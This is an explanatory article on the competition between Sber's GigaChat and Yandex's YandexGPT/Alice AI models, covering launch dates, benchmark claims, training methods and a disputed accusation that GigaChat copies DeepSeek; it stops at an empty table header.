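# The rivalry between Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT (now Alice AI)

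## The two companies, their models and their launches since 2023

GigaChat and Alice AI are the names of two Russian families of AI models and of the chat assistants that run on them. Sber, Russia's largest bank, makes GigaChat. Yandex, the country's largest internet company, makes Alice AI, whose language models were called YandexGPT until October 2025. Both companies released their first versions in spring 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They have since competed for people who want an assistant that speaks good Russian, for businesses that pay to build a model into their own software, and for standing with a government that wants AI made in Russia. The Reuters reporters Bryanski and Fabrichnaya wrote in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states* (June 2026) that Russia lags the United States and China and that the two firms are working to catch up.

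Both assistants are built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it answer questions, write and code. The model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words, and developers usually pay by the token. Training adjusts the model's weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

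Training has two main stages. Pretraining, the first and most expensive, trains the network on general text and produces a base model, which can continue a passage but is not yet an assistant. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions. Yandex described these two steps when it introduced YandexGPT. The model was trained first on books, articles and websites chosen with the help of Yandex's search technology, then on hundreds of thousands of well-written sample answers from crowd workers and the company's own AI trainers. A developer who starts pretraining from random weights trains a model from scratch. Starting from open weights is cheaper. These are weights that someone else has published for download, under a licence that specifies who may use them and for what. Many recent models are also a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the weights process each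 token, so the model's active size is much smaller than its total size.

### A bank and a search company

Sber, formally Sberbank, is a state-owned bank, according to TRT World's *Russia's Sber announces launch of ChatGPT rival GigaChat* (2023). After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States imposed blocking sanctions that bar Americans from dealing with the bank. Sber had already invested heavily in technology to reduce Russia's reliance on imports, a goal that became critical once Western countries cut exports, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2023).

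Anton Frolov, who heads generative AI development at Sber, gave TNGlobal a more technical reason for owning a model. He compares pretraining a model to having a program's source code, and adapting someone else's finished model to patching a compiled program, which is hard and risky. He adds that the original developer may stop releasing new versions. Frolov also wants GigaChat to replace the dozens of apps on a person's phone. Sber also plans to sell other countries help with building models. A Sber executive told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya that such a model would at first be slower than foreign ones and "not as smart", but would fit the buyer country's values.

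Yandex has run its search engine since 1997, according to AK&M's *Yandex's net profit increased 7-fold in 2025*. It has added advertising, taxis, food delivery, smart speakers and a cloud business that rents computing and models to other firms. Its voice assistant, Alice, works across the speakers, the browser and the apps. Yandex (2025) describes itself in its results as a private IT company, and its shares trade in Moscow. Until 2024 the Russian business belonged to Yandex NV, a Dutch-registered parent with a Nasdaq listing. In February 2024 the parent agreed to sell it at a steep discount because of Kremlin demands on foreign asset sales, according to Reuters' *Russia's Yandex reports Q1 revenue rise as market awaits spin-off news* (2024). Stolyarov and Teterevleva reported that a Russian consortium completed the $5.4 billion purchase that July. Yandex moved Alice onto a new model in April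 2024, between the agreement and the first closing.

Yandex uses its models mainly to keep people inside its services. In 2023 it planned to put language models into its other products, starting with Search. By 2026 the plan also included shopping. Yandex expects about 10% of Russian online transactions, worth more than 3 trillion roubles, to pass through AI assistants by 2030, according to *Разработчики фундаментальных моделей, нейросетей и ключевых сервисов*, published in a supplement to the business daily Ведомости (2026).

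### The launches

The table sets each company's main launches beside the rival's nearest one.

| Sber | Yandex | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat, invite-only test: 24 April 2023 | YandexGPT in Alice: 17 May 2023 | just over 3 weeks |
| | YandexGPT 2: 7 September 2023 | |
| | YandexGPT 3 Pro for developers: 28 March 2024; Alice on YandexGPT 3: 19 April 2024 | |
| GigaChat MAX: November 2024 | YandexGPT 4: 24 October 2024; in Alice: 5 December 2024 | 1 to 5 weeks after YandexGPT 4 |
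| GigaChat 2 for businesses: 13 March 2025 | YandexGPT 5: by February 2025 | at least 2 weeks |
| GigaChat 2 for everyone: 14 April 2025 | Alice on YandexGPT 5 Pro: 16 April 2025 | 2 days |
| | YandexGPT 5.1 Pro: late August 2025 | |
| GigaChat Ultra Preview: about 21 November 2025 | Alice AI: 28 October 2025 | about 3½ weeks |
| GigaChat assistant moves to Ultra: 30 March 2026 | Alice AI LLM Flash: 28 May 2026 | about 8 weeks |
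| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra: 7 July 2026 | | nearly 6 weeks after Flash |
| GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning: September 2026 | Alice AI Foundation LLM: about 21 September 2026 | same month |
| GigaChat 4: 26 November 2026 | | about 9 weeks after Foundation |

Sber launched shortly before Yandex, but only to a few testers, who joined through a closed Telegram channel, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Sberbank Launches Own Version of ChatGPT* (2023). Sber promoted GigaChat's command of Russian and its ability to draw pictures, which ChatGPT then lacked. Yandex released its model straight to the public. Anyone with the Yandex app or a Yandex speaker could say "Alice, let's get creative!" and ask for a letter or a party plan, although Alice could not yet take its own previous replies into account. *YandexGPT (language model)*, from systems-analysis.ru, dates that launch to 17 May and YandexGPT 2 to 7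 September. The second version could rewrite text for different readers and was available in speakers, televisions, the browser and the search results page, according to Yandex (2023).

The larger change for Alice's users came in April 2024, when YandexGPT 3 began handling the whole conversation, including follow-up questions. Until then, users had to switch the language model on with a special phrase. Yandex said Alice could now deal with 95% of requests, up from 60%. Developers had received the Pro version three weeks earlier, on 28 March, according to Yandex Cloud's *Third generation YandexGPT models* (2024).

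That autumn Yandex again offered its new model, YandexGPT 4, to businesses first. It could take in about 60 pages of text, four times as much as before, and worked through hard questions step by step. Sber showed GigaChat MAX at its Moscow headquarters in November. The model could hold about 131,000 tokens of a conversation, according to Dubow's critical opinion piece *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (2025). Yandex added YandexGPT 4 Pro to the chat with Alice on 5 December, according to *"Alice" received Yandex's most powerful language model* (2024) on the technology site www1.ru.

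Yandex again released its model before Sber in early 2025. It had opened the base model of YandexGPT 5 Lite by the end of February, as d-economy.ru confirms, and Sber presented GigaChat 2 to business customers on 13 March, in a line-up described in IANS's *Sber presents new neural network GigaChat 2.0*. A month later, both companies released updates to ordinary users within two days of each other. GigaChat 2 could now understand audio files and was free on the web, in Telegram and in the Max messenger, according to www1.ru's *Sber launches updated GigaChat 2.0 neural network for all users* (2025). Alice gained a reasoning mode, photo recognition and fluent English, but only for paid subscribers, as www1.ru's *«Alice» has become even smarter* (2025) reports. Yandex released another version for businesses, YandexGPT 5.1 Pro, at the end of August.

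On 28 October 2025, Yandex introduced Alice AI in its release *Alice, what's new?* and dropped the YandexGPT name. It renamed its strongest models Alice AI LLM (for text), Alice AI Art (for pictures) and Alice AI VLM (for understanding images). The change put the models under a brand that Yandex's users already knew, but Bryanski and Fabrichnaya still wrote "YandexGPT" in June 2026.

Sber followed about three and a half weeks later with GigaChat Ultra Preview and Lightning, a small, fast model whose weights it published (Hipolito, 2025, *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media*). The Preview was still in training, according to Business Report (2025). Ultra reached users of the GigaChat assistant on 30 March 2026, along with a memory for personal facts and automatic web search (MEXC, 2026, *Sber Unveils GigaChat, an AI Assistant of the New Generation*). That version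 was probably GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, which Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* lists as the flagship before 3.5.

The models launched in mid-2026 were for different customers. Alice AI LLM Flash, released in May, is a cheaper model for business documents. Yandex says it cuts processing costs almost fivefold compared with earlier solutions, according to www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI* that July's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra was free in the assistant and, by Sber's measure, wrote long texts up to four times faster. Alice AI Foundation LLM, released in September, is an experimental base model and changed nothing for ordinary users. Yandex uses it to test designs for a later reasoning model meant to power Alice AI's agents, according to Открытые системы (2026) in *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель*.

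### Do the launches answer each other?

The dates suggest that the two companies mostly did not time their launches in response to each other. YandexGPT came out three weeks after GigaChat, which is far too short a time to train a large model, so Yandex cannot have built it in reply. Yandex had already published a research model with 100 billion parameters in June 2022. A company can move an announcement to answer a rival, but annual schedules explain the timing of these announcements better. Yandex gave Alice its spring upgrade on 19 April in 2024 and on 16 April in 2025, and its autumn launches in those years fell on 24 October and 28 October. Sber has released a new top model every November since 2024.

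Some of these dates are those of company events. Yandex presents Alice at its own conference, "Alice, what's new?", which it held in April and October 2025, and Sber showed GigaChat 4 at AI Journey, its annual AI conference. According to Dubow, however, Sber presented GigaChat MAX at its headquarters. Both companies have also announced products before finishing them, as one would expect of firms with a date to meet. Sber announced Ultra Preview when it was half-trained, and most of what Yandex promised for Alice AI in October 2025 was to come "soon".

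The companies' launches two days apart in April 2025 seem to reflect similar release schedules more than a direct contest. Yandex tends to sell a new model to businesses before bringing it to Alice, with a gap of 22 days for YandexGPT 3 and six weeks for YandexGPT 4. Sber did the same with GigaChat 2, bringing it to consumers after a month. Both companies had released their new models to business customers in late winter, so both were due to reach consumers in April.

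One company may still have moved an announcement by a week to spoil the other's news. The 2026 launches are also harder to explain by habit, because those in May, July and September match no earlier pattern. September is the most likely case of a reaction, though perhaps to the government rather than to the rival. Ведомости reported that a new AI law had formally left Sber as the only company in the category of sovereign models, those developed wholly in Russia, and that Yandex had only just "returned to the big game" with a model trained from scratch.

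The companies seldom mention each other by name. Sber's developers did in 2025, when they complained that YandexGPT's makers disclose too little about its training and design, and that it is not fully pretrained on Russian texts. Frolov told TNGlobal, without naming any companies, that those that adapt open models spend enormous effort and break the model's core knowledge in the process. In October 2025 Yandex claimed that on everyday questions Alice AI "outperforms all other neural networks available in Russia", which include GigaChat.

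The companies come closest to contradicting each other directly on agents, models that carry out a task rather than just describe how to do it. In the same release, Yandex called Alice AI the first neural network in Russia able to complete a task from start to finish, but listed the agents themselves among the features still to come. Thirteen months later, Sber presented long, independent work as something the leading foreign models could do and now "a Russian neural network" could too, according to the business agency ПРАЙМ (2026) in *Сбербанк представил новую языковую модель GigaChat 4*. Sber's wording implies that no Russian model could do this before, which conflicts with Yandex's claim.

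### What users get

Yandex builds its model into products people already use. Its browser can summarise articles, and Yandex Market shows shoppers a digest of other buyers' reviews, so people can use the model without choosing an AI product. Sber offers GigaChat as a separate assistant on the web or in a messenger, and also uses it in its own financial, retail and digital services. prog.world's *GigaChat MAX* describes two further offerings, an API that lets developers call the model from their own programs and a tool named Studio for building bots.

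Both companies have narrowed the difference. Sber put GigaChat 2 into its smart speakers in April 2025 (www1.ru, 2025). Yandex announced business tests of YandexGPT in June 2023 (Interfax, *Yandex to open YandexGPT to testing for business customers*, 2023) and later opened its API to everyone (Yandex, 2023). With Alice AI, Yandex also has its own chat page, so people can now go directly to its assistant, as they can with GigaChat.

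Alice AI answers questions with text, pictures, videos and places from Yandex Maps. In October 2025 Yandex planned for it also to turn spoken thoughts into lists and reminders, answer questions about a 500-page document open in the browser, and order a taxi or send a friend a cake through Yandex Go, the company's app for rides and deliveries, with the user confirming at the end. Some of this has arrived, in a different order. During 2026 Yandex added product selection to the assistant, then a protocol that lets shops connect to purchases made inside it. In September it was still testing designs for the reasoning model meant to let users hand over whole tasks.

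GigaChat 4 can plan a task the user describes, call other programs, check the result and correct its mistakes, working in the background for several hours if needed. It can take more than a hundred steps and process up to a million tokens at once, or 2,000 to 2,500 pages, according to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a press text. In Sber's own tests, it built a multiplayer simulation of an operating system from a single request and moved a classic Mario game to the Mac without the source code. For users who don't program, Sber promises more accurate answers to hard questions and better use of the assistant's built-in tools. Сергеева (2026) reported in *Сбер представил флагманскую модель GigaChat 4* that companies that want to keep their data in-house can use a smaller version, GigaChat 4 37B, which runs on one or two graphics cards.

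## Benchmark claims and what they show about quality

Yandex claims that Alice AI beats its Russian rivals on everyday questions, while Sber described GigaChat Ultra Preview as first on MERA, a Russian-language benchmark. These claims could both be true because the companies measure different things. MERA tests models on fixed questions and ranks them on a public leaderboard. Yandex relies mostly on side-by-side comparisons, in which a judge reads two models' answers to the same question and picks the better one.

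### How MERA works

*MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 21 tasks. Eleven are problems in arithmetic, logic, common sense and similar areas that people can solve without special training. Six are closer to exams and include programming, quiz questions and questions in the style of Russia's school-leaving exam. The other four test ethics, such as whether a model recognises hate speech, and don't count towards the total score because people disagree about the right answers.

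MERA's organisers publish the questions but keep the answers to the scored tasks private. A developer downloads the questions and runs its model on them with MERA's code, which fixes the wording of the instructions and the number of worked examples the model sees. Each task has several versions of the instructions, spread evenly over its questions so that no single phrasing favours one model. The developer uploads the model's answers and a script scores them. If the developer asks to publish the result, experts first check the log files and the description of the model. Otherwise the result stays private, so a developer can test several versions and publish only the best.

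Each task has its own measure, usually the share of correct answers, and the total is the plain average over the scored tasks. For comparison, Fenogenova and colleagues paid Russian speakers to answer the same questions after training and an entrance test, and used the majority answer. People scored 88.7 out of 100, and random guessing scored 20.5. The best of the 19 models in the paper, the small open model Mistral, scored 40.0.

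The first version of the MERA benchmark suited open models better than commercial ones because its code for multiple-choice tasks compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer, which services such as ChatGPT did not provide. According to MERA, developers have used version 1.2.0 since September 2024, which also accepts written answers from models behind an API. This version has 23 tasks, 15 of them scored, and a human baseline of 0.852 on a scale from 0 to 1.

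The AI Alliance, a Russian industry association, leads MERA, but Sber's staff did most of the work. Sixteen of the MERA paper's 20 authors worked at SaluteDevices, the GigaChat team's affiliation in *GigaChat Family* (2025). That paper credits Fenogenova, MERA's lead author, with evaluation and research supervision for GigaChat. Nikita Savushkin, another MERA author, was on the team that prepared GigaChat's post-training data. According to MERA's *Find a benchmark*, Sber also built SWE-MERA, a later coding benchmark in the series, with MWS AI and ITMO University.

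Yandex also belongs to the AI Alliance. The Alliance's *More Than Just a Prototype* (2026) lists Alice AI and YandexGPT 5 Lite among its partners' products at a Shanghai exhibition, but quotes only one spokesman, a senior Sber executive. The overlap in staff gives Yandex a reason to prefer a test that its main competitor did not write, though it is not evidence that hidden answers reached GigaChat's training data.

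### GigaChat's place on the leaderboard

The table combines the totals that the GigaChat team published in June 2025 with later leaderboard entries. All of them use version 1.2.0.

| Model | MERA total | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 0.852 | GigaChat team, June 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.682 | GigaChat team, June 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.677 | GigaChat team, June 2025 |
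| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.675 | GigaChat team, June 2025 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 0.670 | GigaChat team, June 2025 |
| GPT-4o | 0.642 | GigaChat team, June 2025 |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | 0.712 | Leaderboard, March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.862 | Leaderboard, April 2026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.79 | Leaderboard, May 2026 |

In June 2025, Sber's own developers placed GigaChat 2 MAX just behind three foreign models and ahead of GPT-4o. Two of the 15 equally weighted tasks account for about 0.024 of its narrow 0.028 lead over GPT-4o. GigaChat scored 0.963 against 0.729 on ruModAr, a set of arithmetic puzzles, and 0.581 against 0.457 on the school-exam questions. A small open GigaChat model, with 20 billion parameters, also beat GPT-4o on ruModAr, scoring 0.853. These results would be consistent with the GigaChat models having been trained on similar exercises, though not necessarily ones from MERA.

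ai-sage, the account under which Sber publishes its models, listed "top-1 on MERA" among the highlights of the next-generation GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview. Such a rank soon goes out of date. GigaChat 2 Pro entered the leaderboard in March 2025 with a score of 0.649. An early copy of MERA's *GigaChat 2 Pro* page (2025) shows it in 9th place, and a later copy shows the same score in 38th.

Sber's team entered GigaChat 3.1 Ultra in the MERA benchmark in March 2026, and it stood 22nd on MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* page (2026). Two weeks later, MERA's own team added Claude Opus 4.6, which took first place and passed the human baseline (MERA, *Claude-Opus-4.6*, 2026). Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters to GigaChat's 702 billion, also outscored Sber's flagship and placed 12th (MERA, *Qwen3.6-27B*, 2026).

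The gap between Claude and GigaChat comes partly from the test settings. MERA's team let Claude reason for up to 10,000 tokens before answering, while GigaChat answered directly. This difference matters most on tasks that benefit from step-by-step reasoning, such as finding the longest sequence two strings share, where Claude scored 0.964 and GigaChat 0.17, and multi-step arithmetic, where they scored 0.998 and 0.485. These two tasks account for more than half of the 0.150 gap in total scores. Claude leads by an average of about 0.07 on the other 13, although GigaChat does better on one common-sense task and on writing code.

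GigaChat's MERA scores have also stopped improving along with Sber's other results. Sber reported that GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 67.3 out of 100, down from 71.2 for version 3.1, even though it was far better at programming and following instructions.

The AI Alliance replaced the old test in September 2026 because leading models had reached the human baseline on several tasks and the differences between them had become small (MERA, 2026). The new version, MERA Text 2.0, has 12 private tests in four groups: understanding people, Russian language and culture, the skills agents need, and reasoning. Each group's score is a geometric mean, so one bad result lowers it more than it would lower a plain average. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a plain average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. Old and new totals are therefore not comparable.

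The GigaChat team's table includes no Yandex model, although MERA's introduction names both YandexGPT and GigaChat as models that need independent comparison. MERA's team could test Alice AI without Yandex's participation by running it through a commercial API, as it did with Claude.

### Yandex's side-by-side comparisons

Yandex has used win rates since the start of the rivalry. In 2023 it reported that YandexGPT 2 beat the first version in 67% of cases, according to ailib.ru's *YandexGPT 2 is a significant improvement of the language model from Yandex*. In May 2026 it said that Alice AI LLM Flash, its cheaper model for business documents, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 56% of cases.

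Most of what people ask an assistant to write has no single correct answer, so a script cannot mark it. MERA's first version left out such tasks for that reason, and Fenogenova and colleagues themselves call side-by-side judging by humans the most reliable way to test them.

A 56% win rate is hard to interpret without the number of questions, which www1.ru does not give in its report of the claim. With 500 independent questions and no ties, the standard error would be √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 60%. Flash would be ahead, but perhaps only barely. With 100 questions, the interval would run from 46% to 66%, which includes an even match. The lower end rises above 50% only with about 263 questions or more. If Yandex left out ties, the figure is based on fewer answers, and if it counted them in the other 44%, Flash's lead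 is larger than it looks.

In Yandex's breakdown by task, Flash won 73% of the comparisons in dialogue, 66% in summarising and structuring text, and 61% in finding information in files. All three figures are above the overall 56%, so Flash must have won less than 56% of the comparisons on the remaining tasks. If the three named tasks were of equal size and together made up half of the questions, it would have won only about 45% of the rest. The result is still useful to a company that wants to summarise documents, but it is weaker support for a general claim that the model is better.

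In September 2026 Yandex published two sets of factual questions along with Alice AI Foundation LLM, providing evidence that is easier to check. WikiWebFacts contains short questions and answers about dates, definitions, events and people, which Yandex drew from online encyclopedias and common search queries. HardMultiQA comes from anonymised requests to Alice AI and covers rarer knowledge in fields such as medicine, law, IT and art. Yandex says its model does better than many foreign ones on facts that interest Russian speakers, according to Открытые системы.

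These questions are probably closer to what Russians ask than MERA's puzzles are. They also favour a developer that knows the same search traffic well and may have trained on similar data. Anyone, including Sber, can now run both sets, but later models may learn the published answers. MERA avoids this problem by keeping its answers private.

### Sber's judges

Sber also uses side-by-side comparisons. It reported four "arena" scores for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, ranging from 62.9 to 71.4. Three were explicitly against GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier. If these are win rates, as they usually are in such tests, GigaChat beat GPT-5 about two times in three. DeepSeek V3.2 scored almost the same, from 63.6 to 71.3.

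Version 3.1 scored only 38.3 on one of these tests, while 3.5 scored 69.5. Sber credits the improvement to online reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers during training and learns from their scores. Some of the gain may be in style. If the scoring used in training favors the same kinds of answers as the judge, the win rate can rise without the model knowing or reasoning any better. The GigaChat team admitted in 2025 that it had aligned its models to write "long and aesthetically pleasing chat responses", which some users would find wordy but a judge may well rate highly.

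Sber does not name the judge, but one of the tests is called Validator-SBS-Pollux, which suggests that the judge was a model from POLLUX, a benchmark by Sber researchers. If so, Sber supplied the questions, the judge and the model being tested.

### Both families on the same questions

Both model families also answered the same questions in POLLUX. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) first sorted real chatbot requests into 35 types of task. Specialist panels then wrote 2,100 prompts without copying texts from the internet or books. Human experts marked the models' answers on criteria chosen for each task, mostly from 0 (inadequate) to 2 (excellent).

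GigaChat MAX averaged 1.464 and YandexGPT 4 Pro 1.391, with GPT-4o slightly ahead of both at 1.479. GigaChat scored higher than YandexGPT on 30 of the 35 task types. Its largest leads were on science and mathematics exercises (1.316 to 0.902) and writing code (1.446 to 1.071). YandexGPT scored higher on editing, translation between English and Russian, wordplay for editors, informal role-play and problem-solving.

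This is better evidence than either company's headline claims, because both models faced the same prompts and human experts marked the answers in detail. But the test isn't neutral, because all 11 authors work at Sber and Sber's researchers designed the scoring system. The models also date from 2024, and both companies have replaced them several times since.

A newer comparison, of small models, favours Sber much more strongly. FriendliAI's *GigaChat3.1 10B A1.8B*, which appears to be a copy of Sber's own model description, gives GigaChat 3.1 Lightning 46.7 on one arena test and YandexGPT 5 Lite 17.9. On a second, based on POLLUX, the scores are 55.7 and 10.3. But YandexGPT 5 Lite was about a year older, and on the first test it beat the previous version of Lightning, which scored 14.3. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a Chinese model with only 4 billion parameters, outscored all of them on both tests.

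These results don't show which company has the better model today. Alice AI LLM Flash's 56% comes from a comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, while GigaChat 3.5's scores come from a comparison with GPT-5 on different questions, so they can't be put on one scale. Even a shared opponent wouldn't be enough, because a model can beat GPT-5 more often than its rival does and still lose to that rival directly. A fair test would give current versions of both models the same unpublished questions, with a judge who doesn't know which model wrote which answer.

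### The distance to foreign models

Comparisons with foreign models are easier, because Sber publishes detailed tables. GigaChat 3.5's base model is about level with DeepSeek's.

| Average score, base models | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 72.3 | 71.9 | 71.5 |
| Mathematics | 78.1 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Programming | 71.9 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

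Some individual scores differ much more than the averages do. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GigaChat scores 85.28 and V4 Flash 88.68. On the harder MMLU-Pro, GigaChat leads 74.54 to 65.86.

The advantage disappears after post-training. The finished GigaChat 3.5 averages 60.1 across 15 tests, while DeepSeek V3.2 averages 61.0. The widest gap is on Terminal-Bench 2, where a model carries out tasks in a command line. GigaChat scores 13.48 and DeepSeek scores 29.21. Sber left the newer V4 Flash out of this second table, although it had included its base version in the first.

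GigaChat 4 scored 80.89 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark in which a model repairs real faults in open-source software and automatic tests check the repairs. GigaChat 3.5 had scored 42.6 in July. Without extended reasoning, GigaChat 4 scored 80.82. *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the GigaChat 4 scores to Sber's technical report.

On DeepSWE, which uses longer software projects, GigaChat 4 scored 35.40% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.34%. The DeepSeek model is probably much smaller, since its predecessor, V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters and GigaChat 4 has 708 billion. Sber promotes GigaChat 4 for work that runs for hours without supervision, and DeepSWE is the more relevant of the two tests for that use. Faisal adds that Sber did not compare GigaChat 4 with the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, so GigaChat 4 may trail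 the best of them by even more.

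## How each company trains its models and what it releases openly

Sber's developers say they train every GigaChat model from scratch. Yandex did the same with its early open models, then built its flagship on Chinese weights, and returned to full pretraining in 2026. Whether a company trains from scratch largely determines how much computing power it needs. Sber's claim to do so has been challenged by an accusation that GigaChat is a disguised copy of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model.

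### How Sber pretrains GigaChat

The paper *GigaChat Family* is Sber's fullest account of its methods. It describes a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion weights, about 3.3 billion of them active for each token. The GigaChat team trained it on 9.5 trillion tokens. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program sorted the pages by language, and models picked out the educational and informative ones. This left 4.4 trillion tokens of web text, of which 63.76% was English, 26.49% Russian, 7.80% Portuguese and 1.90% Arabic. Sber has complained that YandexGPT is not fully pretrained on Russian texts, but neither is this GigaChat model.

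The team added 630 billion tokens from books, articles and reference works, 230 billion of program code and 9 billion of synthetic text, meaning text generated by other models. Because good material was scarce, the team trained the model on the code between five and six times on average, and on the synthetic text nine times. The team also built its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It tested more than a hundred versions to find the one with the longest tokens, because a model needs less computation when the same text takes fewer tokens.

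For post-training, the team used about 250,000 examples and then direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The method tries to widen this gap:

β₁ × log(p(better) ÷ p₀(better)) − β₂ × log(p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse))

Here p is the probability the model gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability a fixed reference model gives it. The standard method sets β₁ and β₂ equal, and a model can widen the gap just by making the worse answer very unlikely, even if the better one also becomes less likely. The team blamed this for invented facts and unstable training. It gave the two answers separate weights to favour raising the better one's probability, and added a term to stabilise the result.

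Sber's later models are much larger and rely far more on synthetic text. For GigaChat 3, Sber used about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, including questions and answers drawn from source texts and millions of mathematics and programming problems with solutions. For GigaChat 4, it raised the pretraining target from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, according to *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026). Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to the number of active weights times the number of tokens. By that measure, GigaChat 4, with 41 billion active weights, took about 26 times as much computation as the model in the 2025 paper.

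### Yandex's detour through Chinese weights

Yandex trained YaLM-100B, its 2022 research model, from scratch in 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100 chips. For YandexGPT 5 (February 2025), it pretrained the small Lite model itself but started the stronger Pro model from the published weights of Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Yandex then trained Pro further on its own data and did its own post-training.

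Alibaba had trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, and all 32 billion weights of this model are active for every token. By the same rough measure, the pretraining that Yandex did not have to repeat took about 11 times as much computation as Yandex later spent pretraining Alice AI Foundation LLM, its 2026 model trained from scratch.

Alice AI LLM, the closed flagship of October 2025, very probably started from Qwen too. It has 235 billion weights in total, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* that Yandex's technical report on Foundation also describes a move from further training to full pretraining.

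That move forced Yandex to rebuild its training data. A model that starts from random weights has to learn everything from its developer's data, including the general knowledge that Qwen's weights already contain. A developer that starts from Qwen can concentrate on what is missing, such as Russian law or literature. Darth Sahara reports that Yandex doubled the amount of factual web text. It also applied augmentation, which adds altered versions of existing texts, to the whole collection instead of a few sources. This raised the score on HardMultiQA, Yandex's own test of rarer knowledge, by about 5 percentage points.

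Foundation's main pretraining used 17.5 trillion tokens. Yandex then extended the model's context window to 256,000 tokens in two steps and finished by training it on reasoning and agent data. For mathematics, it filtered web documents and kept about one in 140,000, which yielded 27 billion tokens. Yandex says the resulting model beats the old 235-billion-parameter one in 75% of cases with a third as many parameters. The newer model also had newer data and methods, so the figure doesn't prove that starting from scratch is better in itself.

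### Is GigaChat a copy of DeepSeek?

Duo:Uno (2025) make the accusation against Sber at greatest length in *A Study in Large-Scale AI Provenance Fraud and Its National Security Implications*, arguing that GigaChat 2 and 3 are lightly modified versions of DeepSeek V3. The source is weak. Duo:Uno is the pen name of self-described television showrunners, and the moderators of LessWrong, the forum where they posted the text, rejected it under a rule against work that relies heavily on a language model.

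Some of their evidence is real. The configuration file of GigaChat 3 Ultra lists its architecture as "DeepseekV3ForCausalLM", and the model is close in size to DeepSeek V3. GigaChat 3 Ultra has 702 billion weights, of which 36 billion are active, while DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active. Valentin Mamedov, who leads pretraining for GigaChat, replied on the Russian technology site Habr that the team "took the architecture as a basis, but by no means the weights", as quoted by Duo:Uno.

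A network's architecture is the plan that sets how many layers it has, how they connect and what each one calculates. Software reads the architecture's name from the configuration file, and a developer can use the same architecture with newly trained weights. Sber had borrowed from DeepSeek openly before. The GigaChat team's 2025 paper credits DeepSeek's work on experts, and the files of ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct* include code named after DeepSeek. Yandex has done something similar. Hugging Face, where both companies publish their models, labels the architecture of YandexGPT 5 Lite "llama", after Meta's models. Foundation has the same total and active size as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, though equal sizes alone are weak evidence of a connection.

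GigaChat 3 also differs too much from DeepSeek V3 to be a simple copy. It has 64 layers instead of 61, half as many attention heads (the parts that relate one token to others) and a different tokenizer. Someone could still cut down DeepSeek's weights, add layers and retrain the result, and Duo:Uno believe Sber did this to hide the model's origin. But they treat the similarities as proof of copying and the differences as proof that Sber hid it, so almost any configuration would fit their view.

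Their hardware argument is better. DeepSeek needed 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, and Duo:Uno count only about 1,000 older V100 chips and 700 A100s in Sber's public disclosures. The same training would indeed take far too long on those chips. But it would take about two months on 2,000 chips as fast as DeepSeek's, so the argument depends on what Sber has acquired since. Duo:Uno also assume that Sber had no chips that could calculate in FP8, a format that stores each weight in one byte. However, Sber says it trained GigaChat 3.5 in FP8 at every stage, and its team used 32 Nvidia H100s, which support FP8, for its March 2026 entry on MERA.

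Anyone with enough storage could test the charge against GigaChat 3 by comparing the two sets of weights, which are both public. Copied weights should still resemble the originals layer by layer, unless they were retrained very heavily. Duo:Uno reports no such comparison. Nobody outside Sber can make one for GigaChat 2 MAX, because Sber has not published that model's weights.

The evidence so far suggests that Sber reused DeepSeek's architecture, but nobody has shown that it reused the weights. Sber could also have trained on text that DeepSeek's models generated. Its description of GigaChat 3.1 does not name the models that produced its 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, so a model "trained from scratch" could still have learned from the output of foreign models.

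The later models are harder to describe as copies. GigaChat 3.5 has 432 billion weights and combines ordinary attention with linear attention, which needs less computation. Sber also published checkpoints, or saved stages of the model's training, which let outsiders follow how it developed. But Sber still borrows from other developers. A press text in ITWeb calls GigaChat 4's architecture proprietary, while Antipov reports that it handles long texts with DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

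### What each company has published

| Date | Model | Total weights | Active weights | Type | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
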